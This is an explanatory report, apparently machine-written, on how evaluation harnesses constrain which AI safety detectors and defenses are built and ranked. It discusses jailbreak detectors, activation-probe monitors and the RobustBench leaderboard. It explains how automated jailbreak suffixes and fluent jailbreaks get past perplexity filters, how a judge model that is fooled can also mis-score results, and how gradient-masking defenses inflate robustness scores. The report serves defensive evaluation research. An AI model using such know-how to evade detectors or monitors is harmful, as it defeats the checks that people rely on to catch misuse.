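# How the interface of an evaluation harness shapes which AI safety methods get built

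## What an evaluation harness accepts as a method

An evaluation harness is shared software that runs different methods or models through the same test and scores them the same way. AI safety researchers use harnesses to compare defenses against attacks, detectors for dangerous inputs, and techniques for explaining what happens inside a model. A harness can't score even a good method unless that method works with the inputs the harness provides and returns its result in the expected form.

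These limits may have influenced which safety methods researchers build. In this report, *steering* means a change in what researchers build that is due to the harness rather than the merit of the methods. Often, though, it is also plausible that researchers left a method alone because it worked badly, in which case a harness that excluded it did little harm. Telling these two explanations apart requires knowing something about how a harness comes to exclude a method.

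### Benchmarks, harnesses and leaderboards

People use the words "benchmark" and "harness" loosely. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 harnesses from across machine learning and distinguished the terms as follows. A benchmark consists of the tasks, the data, the reference answers and the scoring metric. A harness is the software that calls the model, handles errors, computes the metric and reports the result. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks the results, and its organizers may set an *admission rule*, a written condition that a method must meet to be listed.

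MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, is a benchmark, and the LM Evaluation Harness is a harness that can run it along with many others. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop the harness, write in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) that its purpose is to run any benchmark on any model. They also give good reasons to think that a harness affects the scores it produces. Three implementations of MMLU produced different scores and ranked the same models in different orders. On a set of school science questions called ARC-Easy, the model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4 percent when the software compared the probabilities of the answers' full text, but 26.5 percent, about the level of guessing, when the model had to pick a letter from a list. They write that if the letter format had been the norm from the start, they could plausibly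 have concluded that their training data was garbage.

"Harness" now also commonly means an *agent harness*, the software around a model that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this from an evaluation harness. Here, "harness" refers only to the evaluation harness.

A harness's *interface* is like a function signature, which in programming specifies what a function takes in and what it returns. The interface does the same for the method under test, and also fixes the conditions under which the method runs, such as time, memory and network access. Ryan's blog post *Anatomy of an Eval Harness* traces a single call in the LM Evaluation Harness. The software turns a prompt and a candidate answer into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs the model once, reads off the probability the model gave to each token of the answer,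 and adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. The signature is therefore "text in, log-probabilities out", which a chatbot that returns only text cannot meet.

Most harnesses support a fairly narrow set of running conditions. Of the harnesses Zhao and colleagues examined, 94.7 percent could run a fixed batch of inputs through a model, but only 31.6 percent could run an interactive loop of several turns, and 7.0 percent could evaluate a live stream of traffic.

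### Three detectors, step by step

The glossary of the US standards agency, NIST (2025), covers the four problems for safety methods that matter most here. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has modified to make a trained model misclassify it or misbehave. A *jailbreak* is a prompt meant to bypass restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusal to assist with misuse. A *trojan* is a malicious, hard-to-detect change to the model itself that takes effect when the attacker gives a signal. An *out-of-distribution* input needs no attacker. It comes from a different time or different conditions than the training data, like an X-ray from a type of scanner that produced none of the training images.

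The *perplexity filter* is the simplest detector to explain. Some attackers find jailbreaks by automated search, letting a program try strings of tokens until the model stops refusing, and the strings it finds tend to look like gibberish. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns unusually low probability. The usual formula, as *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives it, is

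PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token))

where n is the number of tokens and p(token) is the probability of each token given the ones before it.

In an invented example, a model gives the five tokens of a prompt probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.05. Their natural logarithms are −2.30, −0.69, −1.61, −0.92 and −3.00, which average −1.70. The perplexity is exp(1.70), or about 5.5, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among five or six equally likely tokens at each step. If the last two tokens are replaced with gibberish to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, the perplexity rises to 100. A filter with a threshold of 50 passes the original prompt and blocks the altered one.

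*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that the small model GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137 and "This film is goodd" about 1,045. One typo raises the perplexity more than sevenfold, which suggests that typos will cause false alarms. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set a perplexity filter's threshold at the highest value found among plainly worded harmful requests, then tested prompts that carried a 20-token suffix from an automated search. The filter caught practically all of them on five models, but it also flagged about 6 percent of ordinary instructions on average. A variant that checks the text in windows of ten tokens flagged about 9 percent.

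The perplexity filter has become less useful, for reasons unrelated to harnesses, because many later jailbreaks are fluent prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of such attacks. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. Leaving the filter out of a harness would lose nothing against attacks of this kind.

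An *LLM judge* is a language model that assesses a text. A developer writes a template with the question ("does this request seek help with a cyberattack?"), a program inserts the text, the judge writes a verdict, and the program converts the verdict into a label or a number. The term covers two roles that are easy to confuse. The judge can be the *harness's scorer*, which marks other methods' results, for example by deciding whether a model's answer to a jailbreak was harmful. According to Anthropic, a model in this role can grade open-ended answers that code cannot, but it costs more than code, varies from run to run, and needs calibration against human graders. The judge can also be the *method under test*, in which case it is the detector. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) calls this a text monitor, a second language model that reads the protected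 model's inputs and outputs.

Both roles can occur in one experiment. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label the test data, with manual checks on samples, and then measured other language models as detectors against those labels. If a harness used the same model in both roles, a text that fooled the model would escape detection and also be scored as harmless, so the error would go unnoticed.

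A *multi-step detector* needs several model calls, altered copies of the input, or a whole conversation before it decides. The detector in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *JailGuard*, relies on the observation that attack prompts are brittle: change a few characters and the attack often fails, while an ordinary question still gets much the same answer. It works like this:

1. Make N slightly altered copies of the prompt, for instance by inserting punctuation, swapping in synonyms, or translating the text into another language and back.
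2. Send every copy to the protected model and collect the N answers.
3. Turn each answer into a vector and compute how similar every answer is to every other.
4. For each pair of answers, compute how far their patterns of similarity diverge.
5. Flag the prompt if any divergence reaches a threshold, or if all the answers are refusals.

JailGuard's threshold for text was 0.02 on GPT-3.5, and two example text attacks reached 1.12 and 0.22. It used eight copies by default, but accuracy did not drop much with four. An earlier method, *SmoothLLM* (2023), also perturbs copies of the prompt but aggregates the answers differently. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes it as checking each answer for a successful jailbreak with a yes/no function, taking a vote, and returning one of the answers that agree with the outcome. SmoothLLM therefore returns text while JailGuard returns a flag, which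 matters when both have to run in the same harness.

### An invented harness

Suppose an organizer builds a harness for jailbreak detectors with the following interface. For each test prompt, the harness runs the protected model once and records its *activations*, the internal numbers that the model computes at each layer while it processes text. It hands the detector the activations of one middle layer, as a table A with a row for every token. The detector must return one number, higher meaning more suspicious. It receives no text, cannot call any model, and has no network connection. In short:

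score(A) → number

A *linear probe* fits the interface as is. It multiplies the activations by a set of learned weights and averages the result over the tokens. The probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained work this way, taking the activations from layer 31 of an 80-layer model and outputting a value between 0 and 1. The three detectors above all need an adapter, meaning extra code that supplies the missing inputs or converts the output.

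| Detector | What it lacks | What an adapter would cost | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | The tokens and their probabilities | Passing on the tokens, the last layer's activations and the model's output weights; a small computation per token | Very little. With only a middle layer to work from, the probabilities become rough estimates |
| LLM judge (as method under test) | Readable text, a second model, a numeric output | Passing on the text and hosting the second model; at least one full run of it per prompt | Any reasoning the judge would write out before its verdict, if the adapter reads a number straight from its probabilities |
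| Multi-step detector | Altered copies and the model's answers to them | Opening the model to repeated calls; four or eight complete answers per prompt | The choice of alterations, if the harness prepares the copies in advance |

An adapter for the judge exists. McKenzie and colleagues gave each judge the prompt with two possible continuations, one calling the situation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and compared the probabilities the judge assigned to them, which yields a score between 0 and 1. The multi-step detector already outputs a single number, the largest divergence, but it has to call the model eight times. An adapter that allows those calls changes the test itself, because the harness is no longer single-pass.

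Even a method designed for activations can fail to fit the harness's interface. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) presents a detector that needs one pass and generates no text, and contrasts it with mutation-based methods and LLM judges on those grounds. But the detector averages its scores over a range of layers, so it would run in a reduced form if the harness gave it only one.

McKenzie and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much such a harness would hide, though they come from the related task of spotting conversations where a mistake could do serious harm. With false alarms held to 1 percent, their best probe caught 43 percent of the cases and the best language-model detector caught 55 percent. The invented harness would rank the probe first, at 43 percent, and would not show that a better detector existed. They also found that sending only the uncertain cases from a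 probe to a language model could beat either one alone at a fixed computing budget, but the invented interface couldn't accept that combination either.

The organizer could reasonably reply that the probe used about a millionth of the compute of language-model detectors with similar accuracy. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that the protected model has to compute its activations anyway, so only the probe itself requires extra compute. Someone who must monitor every conversation on a large service may care more about that difference than about twelve percentage points. An interface can reflect a sensible priority and still hide the alternatives. A reader cannot tell from the leaderboard alone whether the organizer considered the tradeoff.

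### Six ways to be left out

The invented harness excludes methods mostly by not providing what they need. Real harnesses also exclude methods in other ways, and the differences matter because each way leaves a different kind of evidence.

The most visible way to exclude methods is a *written rule*, in which organizers state in advance what they will not list, as the leaderboard RobustBench does for robust image classifiers. The rule usually comes with a stated reason, so readers can check whether that reason concerns merit. For instance, a rule may exclude a class of methods because earlier examples appeared secure but were not, and in that case the excluded methods tend to be poor ones.

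A method is excluded when an input it needs is missing, even if nobody decided to exclude it. Biderman and colleagues point out that many commercial services do not reveal the log-probabilities that standard tests require. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested one defense, a perplexity filter, only on Llama-3-8B, because the filter needs access to the model's internals. The comparison therefore has one entry for that defense and doesn't show how well it would have worked on other models.

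*Running conditions* can rule out a method even when it has all its inputs. A harness without a network connection excludes any judge that a company hosts remotely, a memory limit excludes a large local one, and a time limit affects multi-step detectors most. When Ryan profiled the LM Evaluation Harness on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the model's own computation took 98 percent of the running time, so a detector that calls the model eight times will take roughly eight times as long. Such conditions come up in TrojAI, a US government program on finding trojans in trained models. Running conditions can also favor a method in research and exclude it in use. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, notes that existing tools for reading activations target offline research and do not run inside the software that serves models to customers. Khatri's own library lets a probe stop a request before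 the next token appears, but a harness that works from finished transcripts cannot measure that benefit.

The effect of the *metric* is harder to notice, because the method still runs and gets a score. One common metric is the chance that a detector ranks a random dangerous input above a random harmless one. Another is the share of dangerous inputs caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues found that the best probes beat a prompted Llama-3.1-8B on the first metric but lost to it on the second when false alarms had to stay at 1 percent. The second metric can also put methods with coarse outputs at a disadvantage. If SmoothLLM reports the share of eight copies on which the jailbreak succeeded, that share can take only nine values, and perhaps none of them gives a false-alarm rate near 1 percent. A method that scores badly on one metric may therefore look ineffective in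 general when it has failed only at that setting.

*Choice of focus* is the organizers' decision about what the test is for. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two harnesses for defenses against jailbreaks, concentrate on different kinds of defense. A *model-level defense* changes the model itself, for example by further training, while a *system-level defense*, such as an input filter, is added around an unchanged model. Focus also covers the choice of test cases, which can make the accepted methods look better than they are. The Gemini study found that probes trained on short texts failed to generalize to long ones, a failure that a harness with only short prompts would not reveal.

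The remaining obstacle is the *labor of porting*. When a method is allowed and its inputs can be obtained, somebody must still write, check, and maintain the adapter. Biderman and colleagues stress that even a supposedly simple test can take many researcher-hours to implement properly. Unlike a missing input, this obstacle can be overcome with work, since an outsider can bring in a number that the harness computes and discards but can't extract one that a company withholds.

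Porting labor is also the hardest of the six to observe. Zhao and colleagues sorted 16,560 problem reports from users of their 57 harnesses. Unimplemented features accounted for 24.3 percent of the reports, core design choices that blocked an extension for 3.3 percent, and mismatches between the data formats of connected components for 3.0 percent. People file a report after they have tried to make something work, so the reports miss researchers who see that a method will not fit the interface and build a different one. The small figures therefore do not prove that interfaces seldom get in the way.

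## Theory: why a shared test might steer what researchers build

Researchers who drop a method because it won't fit a harness rarely leave a record, so the case that this happens often starts from incentives. It has four steps:

1. A method that fits the harness gets a number that readers can compare with other methods' numbers.
2. A comparable number makes a paper easier to publish.
3. Each published method becomes a baseline that the next paper has to beat under the same test.
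4. Researchers therefore concentrate on methods that fit.

The claim about comparable numbers is mostly about how much work a comparison takes. A team whose method doesn't fit the shared test can still publish a good comparison, but it has to build its own test and run the leading rival methods on it. A team whose method fits avoids almost all of that work.

Benchmark scores matter to researchers because reviewers look for them. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace how AI researchers have judged one another's work since the 1950s. They report that a state-of-the-art result, meaning the best score so far on a recognized benchmark, replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary (though not sufficient) condition for acceptance at the major machine learning venues. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, write that every machine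 learning researcher will eventually face a reviewer who objects that a method was not evaluated on some dataset, or does not lead on it. They also found that every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models reported scores on GLUE, a suite of language tasks. Because they checked only highly cited papers, this finding can't show what happened to papers that skipped GLUE.

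Reviewers have a decent reason to prefer a shared test, because authors can tune their own, even unconsciously, until it confirms the story they like. In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) raises this objection to his own proposal to judge papers by their ideas instead of their leaderboard gains. He answers that explicit predictions and negative controls can make a custom test just as rigorous. Still, research on recommender systems, which has no standard test, shows that the worry is real. Dehghani and colleagues found that the same methods can change rank when a paper uses a different metric. Reviewing norms also vary, and some language-processing conferences have told reviewers not to reject a paper just because it falls short of the state of the art.

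Baselines gain advantages over time. On GLUE, researchers discovered that strong scores on two of the tasks required first training the model on a third, and later papers copied the trick. A new method that can't use such tricks starts at a disadvantage. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that established methods inherit years of tuned settings and training recipes, and that a new approach must recreate much of this just to become comparable. But beating a strong baseline is what makes a result worth having. Dehghani and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes a decade of stagnation in information retrieval to comparisons with weak baselines.

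Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion follows only if researchers respond to the incentive and have a workable alternative to give up. There is little evidence on whether they respond to it. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) notes that there are few measurements of how researchers use language-model leaderboards in everyday work.

### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues call benchmarking a lottery because a method's reputation depends partly on whether it happens to suit the tasks its field has adopted. They tested this by re-scoring existing results from SuperGLUE, which averages a model's scores on eight language tasks. They ranked more than 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first on at least one set, and the 70 sets produced almost 60 different top-three rankings.

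Image models gave a similar result. The team compared rankings of 32 models on the 19 tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark using the Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Rankings on a single task had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, so they disagreed on roughly one pair of models in five. Some tasks had negative correlations. For seven methods that learn to play Atari games from recorded play, the ranking on one game had an average correlation of only about 0.49 with the ranking across all 46.

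These figures show that the choice of tasks can decide which method wins, among methods that all completed the test. They don't show that anyone built something different as a result. The SuperGLUE figures may also overstate the problem, because many of the models were variants of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and models with similar scores easily change rank.

The paper comes closest to discussing an interface in its remarks on GLUE's format. Dehghani and colleagues count seven of GLUE's eight tasks as requiring a model to relate two or more sequences of text. That suits Transformers, which can compare the sequences directly, and they suggest that equally plausible tasks might have encouraged work on convolutional networks, an older design. They add that many setups that do well on GLUE are too expensive to use at scale. If they are right, an input format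 favored a family of methods partly for an ability that practitioners often couldn't afford to use. But we can only guess what researchers would have built under another format.

### Monoculture, and what else could have caused it

Koch and Peterson make the stronger claim that benchmarking changed what researchers built. They conducted 45 interviews, read archives, and searched 90,000 papers published in 14 venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords belonging to five approaches to AI. They conclude that the field has become an "epistemic monoculture", organized around one research program (ever-larger neural networks) and one value (predictive accuracy). They propose career risk as the mechanism. If a contribution counts only when it sets a record, the safest plan is to slightly change the method that holds the current record.

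In their data, the number of papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, began rising sharply in 2013, while the number on other approaches stayed flat. They treat flat output as decline because the field as a whole was growing so fast. The other approaches did lose share, but researchers kept working on them while deep learning grew.

The dates fit poorly with a simple version of the theory. DARPA, the US defense research agency, organized the first of these competitions in 1987, and for about 25 years afterwards several families of methods competed on benchmarks and none took over. The narrowing came after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. AlexNet was nearly identical in design to a network from 1989, but its makers could train it on graphics processors, which let them go from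 10,000 adjustable parameters to 60 million. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that rival methods could not exploit this hardware or the new large datasets as fully, and they give a large role to the technology companies that paid for the bigger models. In their view, benchmarking created the conditions for the narrowing, while peer review and theory had preserved some variety until then. This reading seems reasonable, but it makes the shared test one cause among several.

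A shared test can also open a field to a method that expert opinion would have kept out, as the earliest contest did. Theory-minded linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models, a statistical method for recognizing speech, as "dumb engineering". In 1987 one of these models narrowly beat a rule-based system, and the next year it won decisively against more competitors.

Methods may also influence tests. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the study, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning: benchmarks rewarded accuracy, where deep learning excelled, and researchers had fewer other ways to judge the networks because nobody could easily explain how they worked.

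### What a ranking can support

Benchmarks have defenders, too. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* remarks that by the rules of statistics they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, try to say when they work, using validity theory, which psychologists developed to decide what a test score entitles them to conclude. Their general form is

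M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the set of scores for a group of models F, A is the set of additional assumptions, and I is the conclusion. A score supports a conclusion only as well as the evidence supports the assumptions.

Anyone who concludes from ImageNet that one model is better than another at classifying images in general assumes that the ranking would hold on other images. There is good evidence for this assumption. When researchers rebuilt the test set from scratch, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse, but their order stayed the same. Another team found that 16 models kept almost the same order on other image-classification tasks. The lottery is therefore not universal. These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark mixes much more varied tasks, from recognizing pets to judging the distance of a vehicle.

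For harnesses, the more useful part of the theory concerns negative conclusions, such as that something can't be predicted. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, entrants tried to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, using years of survey data on their families. Across 160 submissions, the best score on any outcome was 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Freiesleben and Zezulka reject the strong conclusion that life outcomes are unpredictable. They argue that it would require, among other things, a set of models diverse enough to include one close to the best possible. They think the challenge did fairly well on diversity but had too little data.

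The same condition applies to a leaderboard for safety methods. If the interface accepts only one family of detectors, the top score shows how far that family has come, but not whether another kind of method would work better, however many entries there are.

### From datasets to interfaces

All of these writers write about tasks, datasets and metrics. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide a benchmark into a learning problem, a dataset, a metric and a leaderboard. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, review about 100 critiques and define a benchmark as test datasets combined with metrics. Extending the argument to the harness's interface is an inference, and the analogy is imperfect in two ways that have opposite implications.

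A method that fits the interface but scores badly on the metric still appears in the results table, where readers can question whether the metric was fair. If a method doesn't fit the interface, it is missing from the table and readers have no result to question. This suggests that interfaces could steer research more strongly than metrics do. But an interface's effects should be easier to undo, because an outsider can sometimes write an adapter, whereas engineering cannot turn an accuracy score into a measure of how well people understand a model.

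Lotfi and colleagues come closest to the claim about interfaces, arguing that benchmark culture rewards work compatible with standard pipelines. They worry especially about safety and interpretability, where researchers haven't agreed on what counts as success and a shared test could commit the field to a poor proxy for it too early. They also state the main objection, that nobody can observe an idea that was never pursued. The neglected ideas they cite, such as early neural networks, all succeeded in the end. They reply that people protect biodiversity without knowing which species will turn out to matter. That supports funding a wide range of research, but it isn't evidence that any particular harness held back any particular method.

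Incompatibility can at least be measured. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince et al., 2023) reports that popular machine learning frameworks can lose more than 40 percent of their key functions when moved to different hardware. That incompatibility is between software and chips, one level below a harness, and the figure doesn't measure how many researchers gave up an idea because of it.

### One author's choice

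Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) model the decision to pursue a scientific idea as depending on its expected value and practical cost. A similar small model, with invented numbers, shows how an interface could change that decision.

Suppose an author is choosing between two methods. One fits the harness, takes one month, and has a 30 percent chance of a gain that the leaderboard will list. The other doesn't fit the harness and has a 40 percent chance of a real gain, but it takes three months, one to build the method and two to build a custom evaluation and run the competing methods through it.

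The method that doesn't fit is more likely to work, but three months is enough time for three attempts at methods that fit. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. An author who needs a publishable result should therefore choose the methods that fit.

| Method | Chance of success | Months | Successes per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the harness | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
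| Doesn't fit; author builds a custom evaluation | 40% | 3 | 0.13 |
| Same method, once the harness accepts it | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Weaker method, once the harness accepts it | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |

The second and third rows describe the same method with the same merit. Only the interface differs, and it steers the author to the opposite choice. With the harness unchanged, the author would prefer the excluded method only if the custom evaluation took less than ten days instead of two months.

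Suppose that the two months go into an adapter that later authors can reuse. If ten papers use it, that is 0.2 months of work per paper, and the excluded method yields 0.40/1.2, or 0.33 successes per month, slightly better than the method that fits. With these numbers, the excluded method does better once more than six papers use the adapter, but the first author still has a reason not to write it, because that author would spend the full two months. An interface could therefore hold back a family of methods even though the fix would take little work for the field as a whole.

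Steering should also weaken as a leaderboard matures. Higher baselines make gains harder even for methods that fit the harness, and once their chance of success drops below about 13 percent, the custom evaluation becomes the better choice. A researcher who values a real gain at more than 2.25 times one listed on the leaderboard, perhaps because they have a product to protect, would choose the excluded method from the start.

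### Rival explanations

This result depends on the assumption that the excluded method has a 40 percent chance of success. If the chance is really 10 percent, as in the last row of the table, the author ignores the method whether or not the harness accepts it. This case illustrates the simplest rival explanation, that excluded methods work worse and researchers can tell.

A method may perform badly because few people have worked on it. Neural networks lost ground to other methods around 2000 because they were slow and hard to train on the computers of the time. Researchers who avoided them judged their performance correctly but underestimated how much they could improve. Dehghani and colleagues ask how far a neglected class of models would have come with the same time, talent and computing power, which nobody can tell from its current performance.

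A second possibility is that the threat model rules the methods out. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can do and what the defender can use. Someone who buys a trained model without its training data can't use a detector that needs that data, so a harness that withholds the data matches the buyer's situation. Methods that need the data might still be useful to the company that trained the model, but their absence from this leaderboard would be due to the threat model, not a flaw in the interface.

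Finally, *fashion or hardware may drive both the harness and the methods*. If most researchers already work on neural networks with graphics processors, whoever writes a harness will design it for that setup. The harness and the popular methods will then match without either having caused the other. A field's growth can have the same effect. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports interviews in which senior researchers said that benchmarks spread in language processing during a major expansion of the field, as statistical models displaced rule-based ones. Some saw benchmarks as a way to organize progress once personal networks could no longer do it.

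### Three checks

Nobody can rerun a field's history without its harness, so the evidence has to be indirect. But the explanations lead to different predictions.

If a harness steers research, the mix of methods should shift toward those that fit it, beginning after researchers adopt the harness. If the shift was already under way, the harness probably followed the field. Timing alone can't rule out a common cause, such as the arrival of graphics processors, so it helps to compare the field with a neighboring topic that used the same hardware but had no such harness.

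If a family of defenses is missing from one harness's leaderboard but common on another's for the same problem, researchers were able and willing to build it. This makes the first harness's admission policy a more likely reason for its absence. The comparison is weaker when the two harnesses assume different threat models or attract different groups of researchers.

A proper test of an excluded method gives it the inputs it needs, attacks it as hard as it attacks the admitted methods, and counts the extra computation it uses. A strong result refutes the claim that the method was left out because it worked badly, though it doesn't prove that the harness caused the neglect. A weak result supports that claim only to the extent that somebody has put as much effort into developing the method as went into the admitted ones.

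## Leaderboard history: robust image classifiers

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by how well they resist adversarial examples. It is the clearest case of a written rule, because its organizers published three admission rules when it opened in 2020 and gave a reason for each. Researchers have since tested many defenses of the kinds the rules exclude, so we can check how good the reasons were.

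The organizers wanted rules because researchers could not tell which defenses worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. Teams kept publishing defenses that withstood weak attacks, and other teams kept breaking them with stronger ones.

The project's largest leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker knows everything about the classifier and may change each color value in a photograph by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3 percent. Researchers call this limit ℓ∞, after the mathematical norm that measures the largest single change. A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images it labels correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes.

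Most of the strong entries use *adversarial training*. At each training step, a program alters images to fool the current network, then trains the network to label them correctly. The trained classifier runs like any other, which makes it easy to test.

### Three rules and the reasons for them

A classifier must meet three conditions to enter:

1. *Its gradients are not generally zero.* The gradient tells an attacker which small changes to the image would hurt the classifier most. Some defenses round the input so coarsely that tiny changes have no effect, and the gradient vanishes. The image may still have adversarial examples nearby, but the attack has no direction to follow. Attacks that do without gradients are weaker, and custom workarounds are hard to standardize. The organizers also knew of no competitive defense that relied on this effect alone.
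2. *Its forward pass is deterministic.* A randomized classifier can give one image different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. Attackers usually respond by averaging the gradient over many runs, which often works but not always.
3. *It runs no optimization loop at inference.* Some defenses solve a small optimization problem for every image, for example to clean it before classifying it. Computing a gradient through all those steps is very difficult or extremely expensive, and attackers usually need to design a new objective by hand for each defense.

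These rules concern only how well a standard attack can test a network. Anyone with an ordinary, deterministic network could enter it, however they had trained it.

The organizers argued that the defenses their rules exclude often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. They preferred a leaderboard with reliable numbers to one open to every defense. They conceded that this choice could lead to "a potential bias in our leaderboard", and promised to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests for the excluded designs appeared.

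### How AutoAttack produces a bound

RobustBench tests every ℓ∞ entry with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks designed to run without tuning. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it. Two attacks follow the gradient, each with a different measure of how close the classifier is to a mistake. Another looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label, and the last tries random changes without using gradients. A classifier counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

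For example, one adversarially trained network from 2019 labeled 89.69 percent of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 61.74, 59.54, 60.12 and 66.63 percent under the four attacks run separately. Under all four together, it fell to 59.53 percent, about three points below the 62.5 percent its developers had reported.

A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on an image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because a better attack might succeed. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 59.53 percent. Every score on the leaderboard is an upper bound like this, and it is more useful the closer it is to the true value.

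AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy seems close to the true value for most classifiers that RobustBench admits. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers, and for all but one they got a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of the models. On the classifier that led RobustBench in 2021, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 66.58 percent, and adding another strong attack lowered this only to 66.56 percent.

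AutoAttack badly overestimated the robustness of one admitted model. It measured a robust accuracy of 18.50 percent, which the organizers lowered to 7.40 percent by restarting the random attack 30 times. They noticed that the random attack had worked much better than the gradient attacks, which suggests a problem with the gradients. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever this happens.

The bound can be much too high for excluded designs. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) tested DiffPure, a randomized defense that cleans images before classifying them. Its accuracy was 63.60 percent under AutoAttack and 46.84 percent under an attack better suited to the design. The corresponding results for another defense of the same type were 59.53 and 33.48 percent. A leaderboard that ranked these defenses by AutoAttack score would have rewarded them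 for hindering the attack.

By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails, which caused further trouble. Some teams attacked an undefended network and then tested the defended one on the resulting images, most of which were therefore unaltered. When Croce and several co-authors retested one defense in 2022, this method gave an accuracy of 67.0 percent, and using the altered images from failed attacks instead gave 63.9 percent.

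### Were the rules ever lifted?

No. Croce and colleagues still list all three in the project's README, as of May 2026.

The reason may be that their condition is nearly impossible to meet. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defenses they tested. The defenses came from leading conferences, and most of the original papers had tried adaptive attacks. One defense replaced a standard part of the network with a discontinuous one that hides the gradient, and their attack reduced its accuracy from 50.0 percent to 0.16 percent. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, but no single strategy worked on every defense, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If that is right, a reliable standard test for arbitrary defenses will never exist, and the organizers' promise, however sincere, has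 no practical effect.

Researchers tried to create standard tests for particular designs. Croce and Hein included a version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses in their original paper and judged it suitable. But *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) questions its reliability, noting that DiffPure's developers had found cases where the randomized version was weaker than the standard one.

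Language models might eventually change this. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarizes a 2025 benchmark in which the best AI agent broke 75 percent of defenses written as exercises but only 13 percent of those in real research code. AI agents have become much better at software work since then, so these results are weak evidence about what current agents could do.

The organizers have not always applied the rules strictly. Their README lists a network containing a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that computes its output with an iterative numerical solver. The 2022 study that Croce co-authored classifies this design as a test-time defense. The network has a robust accuracy of 64.20 percent on the leaderboard, the same as an adversarially trained network of the same depth and width.

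### The leaderboard from 2020 to 2026

The table shows the best new CIFAR-10 entry of each year in the README, starting with 2019, the year before RobustBench opened. Network names give depth and width, so WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design.

| Year | Training method | Robust accuracy | Network | Extra real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Adversarial training with unlabeled images | 59.53% | WideResNet-28-10 | Yes |
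| 2020 | Adversarial training, larger network | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 | Yes |
| 2021 | Adversarial training with data augmentation | 66.56% | WideResNet-70-16 | Yes |
| 2022 | Adversarial training, redesigned network | 65.79% | WideResNet-A4 | Not listed |
| 2023 | Adversarial training, redesigned network | 71.07% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | Not listed |
| 2024 | Adversarial training, scaled up | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | Not listed |
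| 2025–26 | No new entry | – | – | – |

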